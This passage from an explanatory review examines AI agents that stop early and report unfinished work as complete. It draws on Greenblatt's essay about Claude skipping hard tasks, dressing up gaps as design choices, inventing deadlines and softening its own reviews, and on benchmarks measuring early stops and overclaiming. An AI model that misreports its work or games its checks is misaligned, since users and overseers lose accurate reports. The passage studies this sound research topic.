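Vanik suspected instead that Anthropic rationed thinking when its servers were busy, and many users thought something similar. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied any link between its changes and a shortage of computing power. The evidence for rationing in Vanik's analysis is thin. After March 8, thinking was longer during working hours than off-peak, the opposite of what he expected. The conclusion of the analysis is still that thinking was rationed, because the median signature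 length varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day, compared with 2.6-fold before. But the two highest medians come from hours with only 13 and 50 blocks of thinking. Without those two hours, the variation after March 8 is also 2.6-fold.

### Testing one setting at a time

Before-and-after logs from real work can show that something changed for a particular user, and roughly when. They are weak evidence of the cause, because the tasks, the model, the settings and the user's habits can all change in the same month. According to PC Gamer, Laurenzo said she could reproduce the problem with the same prompt. Repeated runs of the same prompt would have been better evidence than the ratios, but the published figures don't include any.

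Benchmark scores aren't directly comparable if the tasks change between runs. The testing platform BridgeBench reported that Claude's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the two runs had used different sets of tasks, and that results on comparable tasks had changed only modestly, as TechDefused reports.

Anthropic's test of its system prompt was much better designed. It compared performance with and without a single line, so the word limits are the best supported of the three causes. The 3% figure is still hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say whether the extra failures were unfinished tasks or tasks done incorrectly. A 100-word limit could plausibly also do harm by leaving an agent little room to list what it hadn't done, but nobody has reported testing that.

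Latitude ran a small trial that varied only the reasoning effort setting. When the agent had access to tests, it passed 18 out of 18 runs at every level from low to maximum. This counts against the idea that low effort always makes an agent quit early. But the tasks were so easy that nearly every model solved them, whereas Vanik's agents worked for 30 minutes or more at a time on changes across many files.

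Vanik's logs could have supported a better comparison. Anthropic hid the thinking gradually, and about 58% of the blocks were hidden on March 8. Comparing sessions with hidden and visible thinking from the same days would have tested whether the rollout was related to Claude's behaviour, with much less interference from changes in Vanik's work. The return to high effort on April 7 offered another test, but Vanik's data ended six days earlier. If medium effort had been making agents stop early, early stops should have fallen from April 7 among users who had kept the default and stayed the same among those who had set their own effort level.

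## A researcher's account of unfinished work on hard-to-check tasks

Vanik's logs came from programming projects, where a failing test can often reveal missing work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, often gives agents hard-to-check tasks, whose results neither a program nor a quick human review can reliably grade. For example, a program can check that a function sorts a list correctly, but not that a research project tested the right thing.

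Greenblatt described his experience, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* in April 2026. By "misaligned" he means that the models often don't really try to do what they are supposed to do. He doesn't think they are carrying out a secret plan.

### Large tasks, partly done

When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a large task with loosely written requirements, it fairly consistently left part of the task undone and then claimed to have finished. Its final message was often a long list of what it had done, sometimes with tick marks, that omitted or played down what was missing. In one case he asked for a small research project on the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often can't work out that B is A. He told the model that it was working autonomously and should be thorough, but it often skipped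 substantial parts without saying so.

Claude tended to skip the parts that were harder, more likely to go wrong, and difficult to check with a program. In the town library's lending program, for example, it might put every menu item in place but skip importing a messy old catalogue.

The early stops usually came after a lot of work. Opus 4.5 had a context window of 200,000 tokens and often finished just before running out. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens, and the behaviour tended to appear at around 500,000 to 700,000. From then on, Claude kept giving reasons to stop and did the minimum on any further tasks. If another agent pointed out a gap, Claude might reply that it was future work or a documented limitation, or that there was no time, although nobody had set a deadline. Vanik's stop hook caught some of the same excuses.

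When Greenblatt himself asked Claude whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted right away that it hadn't. He thinks this suggests the model may have known at some level that the work was unfinished. But Claude could also have compared its work with the instructions only once it was asked. Greenblatt also noticed that asking Claude to look for issues sometimes led it to assume there was one, so some admissions might just be agreement with what the question implied. Asking the same question after runs that were complete would help distinguish these explanations.

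In one of Greenblatt's smaller examples, he had an agent set up some new computers with an existing script. The script failed and printed errors, but the agent reported only that the task was done. When Greenblatt later found that the machines didn't work and asked why, the agent could tell him that the script had failed. The errors were in the transcript all along, so the agent didn't need any special skill to report them.

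### The async refactoring

Greenblatt's most detailed example is a refactoring, or reorganisation of existing code. He wanted Opus 4.5 to convert a Python project to async, a style of programming in which a program can pause one operation and continue with others. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. Claude first wrote a plan that listed the changes and included testing them. The plan made it fairly clear that the whole project was supposed to use async.

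Claude then wrote async versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones by default. Claude didn't build any of the interruptions or do any testing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code, which Claude hadn't changed. When Greenblatt did a quick check himself, things didn't work.

Claude's report described this as an "additive approach" in which "all sync versions remain for backward compatibility" ("sync" refers to the old style). This wording made the missing conversion sound like a design decision, because keeping old functions can be sensible when other programs depend on them. When Greenblatt asked how the new code worked, Claude didn't mention the gaps. It acknowledged that it hadn't implemented the refactoring only when he asked whether it had.

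He then told Claude explicitly to remove the old versions and use async everywhere. Claude did part of this and again didn't mention that the rest was unfinished. It finished the job only after several more prompts to check whether everything was complete.

Greenblatt suspects the tests were part of the reason, since they called the old functions. Removing those functions would have meant changing the tests or letting them fail, and training may have penalized both. Developers discourage models from editing tests because that is a common way to cheat. If he is right, an agent could leave a job unfinished partly because it had learned not to edit or break tests, which is usually a good rule.

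A programmer in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described almost the same failure with Opus 4.6. The model would add a new version of a function, move some of the code over to it, and declare the refactoring complete while most of the program still used the old version. The programmer had never seen Claude finish the refactoring, or acknowledge that it hadn't, when more than about 100 places in the code called the function.

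### One user's workload

Greenblatt's agents often run for a long time without supervision, in a system where a planning agent starts and directs worker agents. He picks tasks near the limit of what the models can do, and many are unlike ordinary software engineering. He says these conditions probably make the problems more common and more visible, and he expects fewer of them when someone works closely with Claude on typical programming.

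The essay is therefore good evidence that the behaviour exists, but it gives little evidence of how common it is, because Greenblatt doesn't count his runs or say what share of them ended early. Someone looking for unfinished work will also remember the runs that contained it. But his experience makes careless prompting a less likely cause, and he isn't generally dismissive of what agents can do. In an earlier post, he argued that AI can often complete massive software tasks when the results are easy to verify. That contrast fits the idea that checking matters, although the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

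Greenblatt published the essay during the complaints about Claude Code. The changes that Anthropic later blamed for them began in March, so they may have affected his impression of Opus 4.6. They can't explain what he saw in Opus 4.5 before he switched models in February.

His comparison of the two models is less certain. He found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often, and he attributes most of the improvement to its larger context window. But his work changed around the time he switched models, and he saw much more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, perhaps because the new tasks were more likely to elicit it. He expects most of his observations to apply to other companies' models too, although some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was less competent on loosely specified tasks.

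### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that the models have learned apparent-success-seeking. He defines this as trying, across many kinds of task, to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives.

Suppose a training task asks for five analyses, one of them difficult. In one attempt, the model tries all five and visibly fails at the difficult one. In another, it does the four easy ones and writes a confident summary that never mentions the fifth. A grader who relies on the summary may give the second attempt a higher score. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to skip the hard part and not report it. The model may do the same in real work.

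Greenblatt attributes all of this to a mixture of habits and motives that did well in training, together with something like motivated reasoning, rather than to a single goal of looking successful. On this view, Claude can mislead a user without planning to. One commenter thought this was too generous and that everything in the essay fits models that do their best to produce whatever training would have rewarded. Claude readily admits the gaps, which counts somewhat against that reading, because a model set on looking successful would have a reason to deny them. But training may also have rewarded honest answers to direct questions.

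Another commenter, who announced that LessWrong (a forum where Greenblatt also posted the essay) was featuring it, put the argument in general terms. If a grader can't distinguish looking successful from being successful, both earn the same reward. Looking successful takes less effort, so training produces models that optimise for it. The last step needs an extra assumption, because equal rewards alone don't favour the easier option. Either training must also penalise effort, perhaps through a length penalty (a part of the reward that falls as a run gets longer), or real attempts must fail visibly more often than fake ones. Greenblatt mentions both possibilities.

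A small experiment described in the comments shows that rewarding a convincing answer can teach a model to oversell. A researcher trained models on a word game in which pairs of words must appear in a common phrase. The models learned to score well by stressing that their phrases were very common, even when they weren't, and usually didn't mention this in their written reasoning. The experiment can't show that Claude learned to leave work unfinished in the same way, because only Anthropic knows how it graded Claude's training tasks.

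The simplest alternative explanation Greenblatt considers is that the models lacked the ability to do the work. He admits that for many of his examples it isn't clear how much is misalignment and how much is limited ability, and he describes the async refactoring as a mix of the two. The script that failed to set up the computers is better evidence for his hypothesis, because the agent had the error messages and could describe the problem when asked.

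The timing of the stops also suggests that a model may have learned to finish before its context window fills up, because running out could ruin an attempt in training, especially with an older harness that handled compaction badly. Greenblatt finds this explanation less worrying, although it wouldn't excuse hiding the missing work. It fits Opus 4.5 better than Opus 4.6, which began to stop early with hundreds of thousands of tokens left. Even then, a fuller window might contribute, since models become less accurate as it fills.

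He suspects a partly separate problem on the tasks that are hardest to check, such as conceptual arguments and writing, where the models seem to him to barely try. This could happen without any drive to look successful if few training tasks rewarded real effort.

### Checklists, reviewers and a stop hook

Greenblatt didn't design his countermeasures as an experiment. He added them to his own setup as earlier ones proved insufficient.

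| What Greenblatt added | How far it helped |
|---|---|
| Written instructions to be thorough and resist stopping early | Claude often ignored them |
| A checklist to complete before exiting | Some improvement, but Claude skipped steps |
| A second agent to review the work against the instructions | Further improvement, though Claude sometimes answered objections with excuses |
| A stop hook that sent Claude back to the checklist until it declared the work complete | Needed for decent use of the checklist, but Claude sometimes made the declaration falsely |
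| An outer planning agent that split up the task, reviewed the results and assigned missing work | Helped to keep agents focused and to recover skipped parts |

Greenblatt's stop hook required Claude to state that the work was complete, whereas Vanik's searched Claude's last message for suspicious phrases. Claude was still judging its own work, so a false statement could get past Greenblatt's hook. He calls some of these statements lies, although he also writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way. The two remarks are compatible if a model can make a false statement because it ends the run, without anything like a plan to deceive.

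Claude could treat a budget or any hint of hurry in its instructions as a reason to stop. Greenblatt therefore avoids mentioning time and thinks it probably helps to set budgets higher than he would otherwise want. When he questioned Claude about its invented time constraints, it agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to exit. He gives this answer little weight because Claude may understand its own motives no better than another AI reading the transcript would. Breunig (2026) similarly argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything.

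Reviewers gave mostly accurate assessments on simpler cases, especially when Greenblatt told them not to trust the worker's own account. They did worse when the worker had written a persuasive report, or when nobody had told them what kind of problem to look for. When the worker started its own reviewer, the worker sometimes gave it instructions that led to a milder review. Repeated reviews may also become less useful. Greenblatt noticed that reviewers did somewhat worse at judging a project when the worker had already been using reviews to decide what to do next.

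The final setup mostly controlled the problem, but it made the agents slower and their output more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist seemed to do more harm than good because the model spent too long on unproductive steps, but without one it often skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist with separate checks by other agents, often followed by a new worker with an empty context window.

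Where the problems were worst, he estimates that measures he had tailored to the case resolved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of a related one. These figures are impressions, and he didn't run the same tasks with and without each measure, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. He also thinks general-purpose measures, built without his judgment about the particular task, would have worked less well.

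A commenter with a different approach thought Claude behaved worst after setbacks, when a task began to look impossible. The commenter reported that it helped to present failing tests as useful information and partial progress as worthwhile. That could use fewer resources than another reviewer, but the comment gives no comparison either.

### The debate over what the behaviour means

Greenblatt cares about unfinished work partly because he expects AI companies to automate large parts of safety research and eventually hand over nearly all of it to AI. Research that makes models more capable often has a benchmark score to improve, while safety research relies more on arguments about how future models might behave, which experts can dispute for years. Apparent-success-seeking would therefore do more damage to safety work and be harder to notice there. He also thinks much stronger forms of this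 behavior could lead models to tamper with their own grading, or eventually to resist human control, though this worry is more speculative than the one about poor research.

Wei Dai, replying to the essay, argued that honest inability might be the more serious problem. People can already notice apparent-success-seeking on fairly easy tasks. If developers fixed it, models might try hard on safety research and still produce wrong solutions that look right to humans and to the models themselves. This is a good reason not to treat an agent's willingness to finish as proof that its work is sound.

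The longest reply came from an AI company employee, probably Sam Marks of Anthropic. Another commenter calls the employee Sam, and Greenblatt thanks Marks in the essay. The employee accepted the description of the behaviour and found it more common than expected. They later added that they had probably underestimated its importance before reading a draft.

The employee objected that Greenblatt had left out the good news. A few years earlier, many people had thought that models this capable might pursue harmful goals, undermine their own training or systematically cover up mistakes. The employee saw no sign that current models generally do these things, and considered habits that lead to unfinished work less frightening and easier to detect. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had taken a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he called most current models "pretty well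 aligned".

Greenblatt agreed with much of this but changed his mind less. Looking back, he roughly estimated that he would have given only about a 2% chance that models at this level would be schemers (models that strategically work against oversight), so their absence didn't surprise him much. He had wrongly expected companies not to release models that obviously cheat, because he thought training could easily remove the behaviour. He was also less sure than the employee that models never take steps to hide mistakes, since Anthropic had seen an early version of its Mythos Preview model do so in rare cases.

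Boaz Barak of OpenAI sided with the employee. In his essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. In the comments, he counted the problems Greenblatt observed among those that are improving. He wanted research on scheming to focus on detection because he saw little to fix at the moment. Greenblatt replied that clear evidence might never arrive, so work on countermeasures should start now.

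Much of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Nobody in these exchanges denied that Claude sometimes leaves work undone and reports it as finished. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it, which is a more practical question for someone who relies on an agent. Greenblatt's examples suggest asking the model directly and comparing its answer with the transcript, but that only works if the transcript contains the relevant facts.

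### The forecasts so far

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, developers would greatly reduce the behaviour or it would at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI on work like his. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. He was more confident of improvement in agents that stop for no good reason than in agents that oversell their results. He thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the answer.

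The year ends in April 2027. Greenblatt also defined the forecast in relative terms, so as models improve, the tasks must get harder to keep pushing them to their limits. A new model finishing the async refactoring without trouble would be progress for users but wouldn't settle the forecast.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 a day after the essay. It wrote that the model handles long tasks with "rigor and consistency" and finds ways to verify its work before reporting back. One commenter who tried the model found that it did only part of the work less often. The commenter had also heard from a company that builds training tasks for Anthropic that new rules, introduced at least a month before the essay, were meant to prevent some of these behaviours. This second-hand report would fit Greenblatt's view that the problem comes from training. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* says that a later model, Opus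 4.8, can keep working on long-running tasks. None of these statements includes a rate of unfinished work.

The problem hadn't disappeared by November 2026. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on finishing the whole task, for cases where "a turn ends before the work is done". The guide is for developers in general, whose tasks should be easier on average than Greenblatt's. That makes near-elimination on his kind of work by April look less likely than the 45% he gave it, although a large reduction is still quite possible.

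Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Breunig quotes Anthropic as saying that it deliberately limited the model's progress in some AI research skills during training. If the tests drew on those skills, the early exits could be a side effect of that decision rather than Greenblatt's problem on a larger scale. A single rate for one model also isn't enough to tell whether agents are stopping early more or less often than they did in April.

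## Benchmarks and code studies that count unfinished work

Greenblatt's essay and Vanik's logs each describe one person's work, whereas a benchmark gives many models the same tasks. A few benchmarks also record how each run ended, which lets readers compare how often different models stop early and distinguish agents that ended their own runs from agents that ran out of time or turns.

### Rebuilding 104 Python libraries

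*NL2Repo-Bench*, published in December 2025, tests how well an agent can write a whole Python library from a specification. The researchers, from ByteDance and several universities, chose 104 open-source libraries of 300 to 120,000 lines. For each library, annotators wrote a document, averaging about 18,800 tokens, that describes the functions the library's own tests use. The agent starts with this document in an otherwise empty folder, gets one instruction, and then works without human help or a limit on turns. The researchers then run the library's original tests, which the agent hasn't seen, and score the agent by the share that pass.

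The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, passed 40.2% of the tests on average. No model passed all the tests for more than five of the 104 libraries. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that work is missing, because a small packaging mistake can stop otherwise correct code from loading, so the researchers also measured how runs ended. The early-stop rate is the share of runs in which the agent took a finish action within 100 turns. The non-finish rate is the share in which it never took one, because it halted to wait for the user or timed out.

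| Model | Called finish within 100 turns | Never called finish | Average turns | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70.2 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78.4 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 180.7 | 37.0% |

In about 98% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4 worked for at least 100 turns and then declared itself finished. Qwen3-Thinking did so in about 5% of its runs, and GPT-5 in about 2%.

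The researchers suspect that Qwen3-Thinking doesn't test its code because its reasoning leads it to conclude that the code works. Its tool calls partly fit this. It made 2.29 edits for every command it ran, compared with 1.67 for Claude Sonnet 4, and it never used the task-tracking tool. But GPT-5 also reasons before it acts, and it called finish early much less often, so reasoning alone can't explain the early finishes.

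A full context window is also an unlikely cause. The researchers estimate that 180 turns add about 90,000 tokens of conversation, so a run that ends before turn 100 would have about half that. Even with the specification and 50,000 tokens of code, it would be far below the limit of about 256,000 tokens for most of the models.

### What 100 turns can measure

The 100-turn cut-off has some support, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually still had useful work to do at that point. Its scores rose steadily as the researchers raised its turn limit from 50 to 200, and hardly rose after that.

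Other models do different amounts of work in the same number of turns. GPT-5 made 34 tool calls per library and scored 21.7%, while Kimi K2 made 126 and scored 22.7%. The early-stop rate therefore partly measures how much an agent does per turn. It also counts every finish within 100 turns, whether or not the library was complete, and 26 of the libraries have at most 1,500 lines. Counting complete libraries probably made little difference to Qwen3-Thinking's rate, since only one of its libraries passed every test. But neither the turn count nor the test score shows whether a test failed because the agent wrote a function badly or because it never wrote it.

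The researchers already had the data for a better measure. While preparing the specifications, they used a program to list every class and function in the original libraries. Comparing that list with the agent's code would have shown how many functions were missing or empty, regardless of how many turns the agent took.

### Pausing to ask

When GPT-5 didn't finish, the most common reason was that it paused. For example, it would set up the structure of the library and then ask whether to proceed. Its longest run was 165 turns, while several other models had runs of more than 800, so most of its unfinished runs were probably pauses rather than timeouts.

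Pausing to ask a question is useful when someone is there to answer, because it may prevent hours of work on the wrong design. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is better suited to working alongside a person than on its own. In an unattended run, pausing leaves most of the library unwritten, even though the specification already contains what the agent needs to continue. A follow-up could test whether the pauses explain the gap between GPT-5 and Claude by automatically answering each one with "continue". If GPT-5's score rose to Claude's level, the pauses would explain the gap, but a score still near 22% would mean that GPT-5 had trouble with the task anyway.

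Some of the 84.5% may not be pauses. In OpenAI's own Codex, a message to the user ends the turn, so a model used to Codex could end its work with a closing report, and the benchmark would still count the run as never finished. The researchers compared three harnesses and found differences of one percentage point or less, but they tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison is weak evidence about GPT-5. They also describe the 13.4% inconsistently, in one passage as the share of runs in which GPT-5 called finish early and in another as the share in which it halted for confirmation.

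### Showing the agent the tests

The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, working in Claude Code, the complete tests along with the specification. Its average score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18.

Visible tests can show the agent what is still missing, which makes it less likely to stop too soon. They can also reveal details that the agent might have misread in the specification, such as a function's exact arguments. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so the 19-point gain is an upper limit on the points this agent lost to premature completion in the original setup, assuming that it would no longer stop early once it had the tests.

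That assumption may be too generous. On the largest libraries, the score rose only from 25.1% to 35.6%, even though the agent could now run the tests and see which failed. The scores don't show whether it couldn't fix the failures or stopped trying.

### Patient cases closed with work left to do

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents as patient advocates, who help people get care that a clinician has recommended. It simulates 47 real cases. The agent must find out which insurers, clinics and suppliers to contact, get the patient's permission, and place orders or submit forms. A typical case has six required outcomes, which a program checks against the simulation's records. The researchers accepted a case only after a program confirmed that an agent could reach every outcome with the tools and information available, so an agent that stopped early left achievable work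 undone.

The researchers ran 14 models three times on each case. Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of the 1,974 runs. Of the other 1,053 runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called the finish action, and 219 (21%) because it had used all 150 allowed actions. The remaining 90 ended in some other way, and a separate limit of 300 model responses may account for some of them. Most agents that finished early had started the work, and only 3% of the early finishes came before the agent had carried out any operation, such as placing an order.

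The models differed a lot in how they fell short.

| Model | Incomplete runs (of 141) | Runs that used all 150 actions (of 141) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 67 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 102 | 1 |
| Inkling | 130 | 76 |

A larger budget could help Inkling and Muse Spark, but it probably wouldn't help the two Gemini models much, because they never used up theirs. Even if all 219 runs that hit the limit had succeeded, the overall completion rate would have risen only from 47% to 58%.

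This estimate assumes that a higher limit wouldn't change the other runs. It might, because the agents could see how many actions they had left, and Greenblatt had seen Claude treat a budget as a reason to stop. But Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged only 46 steps, so a limit of 150 probably didn't put much pressure on it.

### Did the agents know what was left?

The agents in *BABA-Bench* didn't have the list of required outcomes and had to work out what the case needed from a short brief and from what people told them. An agent could therefore call finish because it didn't know that anything was missing.

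The researchers tested this by giving two models a complete route through each case. According to their outcome records, Gemini 3.7 Flash's completion rate rose from 38% to 97% of runs, and Muse Spark 1.2's rose from 52% to 98%. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that the main problem is finding the route rather than following it. The results are good evidence against the idea that these models are unwilling to do long jobs, since they completed nearly all of them when they knew the steps. But a route also serves as a checklist, so it might keep an agent from stopping early even if the agent could have found the steps itself. Gemini 3.7 Flash also had about 100 actions left on average, so it could have kept looking.

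Some briefs included explicit instructions not to stop early. In one case, the agent has to replace a woman's broken walker, and its instructions say not to stop at finding equipment or starting a request. It must also arrange delivery to her home, safety advice for the meantime and a follow-up appointment. The researchers' route takes 27 operations. None of the 42 runs achieved every required outcome.

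Turning down the reasoning effort also made agents less likely to complete their runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 26% of its runs on the low setting and 38% on high. Muse Spark completed 44% on minimal and 52% on high. Because only the setting changed, these results are better evidence than the Claude Code logs that effort matters. But they don't show how much of the drop came from agents stopping earlier and how much from worse decisions.

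Reviewers found 717 closing summaries in which the agent clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of them (32%) came from runs with a required outcome missing. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and other reviewers settled their disagreements.

### Premature stops among other failures

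*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by researchers at Berkeley and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, introduced MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure, and used it to count failures in 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent systems. One kind is premature termination, defined as ending a dialogue or task before the agents have exchanged all the necessary information or met the objectives.

Premature termination came to 6.2%. This must be a share of all failure labels rather than of runs, because the figures for the 14 kinds of failure add up to 100% and a run can contain several failures. The share of runs that ended prematurely could therefore be higher. Failing to recognise that the task was complete or that it was time to stop was twice as common, at 12.4%. Users on Reddit also complained more about this than about premature termination.

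Three experts agreed closely on how to label failures, but OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the 1,642 transcripts. The experts labelled five transcripts per round, discussed their differences and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88. It was 0.79 on transcripts from two systems that they hadn't used to develop the list. The model's kappa against the experts was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures they had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was one they hadn't marked.

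These figures are for all 14 kinds together. If premature termination makes up 6% of the labels, the 15 transcripts from the three rounds can't have contained many examples, so the high overall agreement may be weak evidence of agreement on this category. The rate also varies between systems, and premature termination was frequent in AppWorld, where a supervisor agent consults specialists for services such as email and music. The researchers suggest that the lack of a fixed workflow made it less obvious when the job was complete. Most of the models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

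*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the same list to 310 transcripts of agents investigating faults in computer systems. For Kimi K2, it reports a 46% increase in premature termination, apparently in failed runs compared with successful ones, and a 43% increase in not recognising when to stop. The same model can evidently quit too soon in one run and continue for too long in another.

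They also class premature termination as a "fatal" failure because it is strongly associated with failed runs. A run that ends before the agent has met the objectives will nearly always fail, so the association follows partly from the definition and doesn't show that the agent would have succeeded if it had continued.

### Requirements that drop out of long lists

Suppose an agent writes a lending program for a town library and leaves out two of the ten requested features, email reminders and a monthly report. It may have decided to stop, or it may have lost track of them. Researchers test whether models lose track of instructions by giving them more and more at once and checking which ones they follow. Most of these tests look at a single answer, not an agent's run.

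*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) introduced IFScale, the best known of these benchmarks. The model has to write a business report that includes every word on a list of up to 500, and a program checks for each word. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68%. *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov's 2026 review of this research, reports that most errors on long lists were plain omissions. With 150 to 200 words, models were noticeably more likely to miss words late in the list than words near the start.

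The 68% figure was out of date within a year. In May 2026 Arize, which sells tools for monitoring agents, repeated the test. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that newer models scored 100% with 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words when given 5,000, though its score dipped once, at 4,000.

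With even longer lists, GPT-5.5 sometimes started the report, then stopped and said it couldn't produce all of it within the limits of the interface. Arize quotes one such message about a list of 4,000 words. GPT-5.5 had managed 99% of a list of 5,000, so it probably stopped prematurely, although it disclosed that it had stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead used up its output on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

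Including a word is about the easiest requirement to meet, but even a high average score can leave gaps. A score of 99% on 5,000 words means that about 50 are missing. If a model follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, fewer than 2% of its answers will follow all 80. Kutomanov describes a 2026 test by Eliav that found a similar result with real rule lists. Once the list reached 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one.

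The same arithmetic matters for much shorter lists. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues tested models with up to ten instructions for a text and up to six for a piece of code. GPT-4o did well on most instructions given alone. It always included a title when asked, but met an exact character count only 62% of the time. Multiplying typical success rates from these results suggests that only about a third of its answers would satisfy all ten instructions, even if the instructions didn't interfere with each other. Some of the decline as the list grows therefore comes from more chances to fail, not from the model giving up.

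A model can also drop a requirement because it conflicts with another, rather than because the model stopped early. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that tension between instructions was an important reason models followed fewer of them as the number increased.

Two older results in Kutomanov's review are closer to what users complain about. In one, models had to keep following requirements that users had introduced at different points in a conversation. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share they met by 22 percentage points on average, so the models could have met many of the requirements they missed. In the other, Qwen2-72B wrote 94% of the required parts when asked for a text of 16,000 tokens, but only 66% when asked for 32,000. This result directly measures long outputs falling short, though for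 a model from 2024.

*AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions from real agent applications, which average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. Many of the constraints concern format or tool use, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean that work is missing. Newer models may do much better, as they did on IFScale.

The choice of checker can affect a score more than the choice of model. In a study by Harada and colleagues, a language model judge scored answers to ten instructions at 0.657, while a program scored them at 0.213. Counts that rely on a model to spot dropped requirements could therefore be far too low.

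### Placeholders in delivered code

There is little evidence on how often agents leave placeholders in the code they deliver. Aider's benchmark counted placeholders, but only on tasks chosen to provoke them. *NL2Repo-Bench* would penalise empty functions through its tests, but doesn't count them separately.

The closest large study is about mocks, which stand in for real components in a test. For example, a test of the library's email reminders might use a fake mail server so that it doesn't send real messages. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Commits by coding agents were more likely than others to change tests and to add mocks to them.

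Mocks are often good practice, so this isn't a count of unfinished work. But mocks can hide unfinished work. If an agent mocks the reminder function itself, the test passes even when the real function is empty. The comparison doesn't show that using an agent leads to more mocks, because people may give agents different kinds of changes to make.

Searching repositories for "TODO" would be an unreliable way to count unfinished work. Programmers leave such comments too, sometimes on purpose, and the search would miss an unfinished function that returns zero and has no comment. The MAST researchers found that many of the checking agents in their transcripts did little more than confirm that the code compiled or look for leftover TODO comments, so an agent could pass such a check by deleting the comment. A useful count would need the original request, to show whether the user wanted working code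 there, and a comparison with human programmers on similar tasks.

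## Agents' final reports compared with what they did

Some of the false completion claims in *BABA-Bench* may have been honest mistakes, because the agents never had a list of the required outcomes. Comparing an agent's report with its own transcript largely avoids this problem. If an agent writes that it read a file, the transcript shows whether it did, and the agent could normally see the same transcript when it wrote the report.

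### Incomplete work, silence and false claims

A researcher checks each verifiable claim in the final report against the relevant tool calls and results in the transcript. If the agent writes "all tests pass", the transcript may contain a passing run, a failing run or no run at all. The comparison doesn't require knowing what the model intended. It also doesn't depend on the quality of the work, since an agent can write correct code and still describe a test run that never happened.

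When the town library's agent has built seven of the ten features, the work is incomplete whatever the agent reports. If it lists the three missing features, the librarian knows what is left to do. If it describes the seven features and omits the others, every sentence may be true, but the librarian could easily assume that the job is done. If it writes that all ten features work, the claim is false. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, an agent could learn to admit every gap and still leave just as much work undone.

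### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, in which agents review a large collection of files and must write a one-page brief and report how they scoped their review. In its five scenarios, the agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews the code that configures a company's infrastructure (100 files), decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), vets 240 mathematical proofs, and plans a software team's next round of work from 519 backlog documents.

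The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. Eight were proprietary models, which worked in their own companies' harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they worked in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, so there were 1,140 runs.

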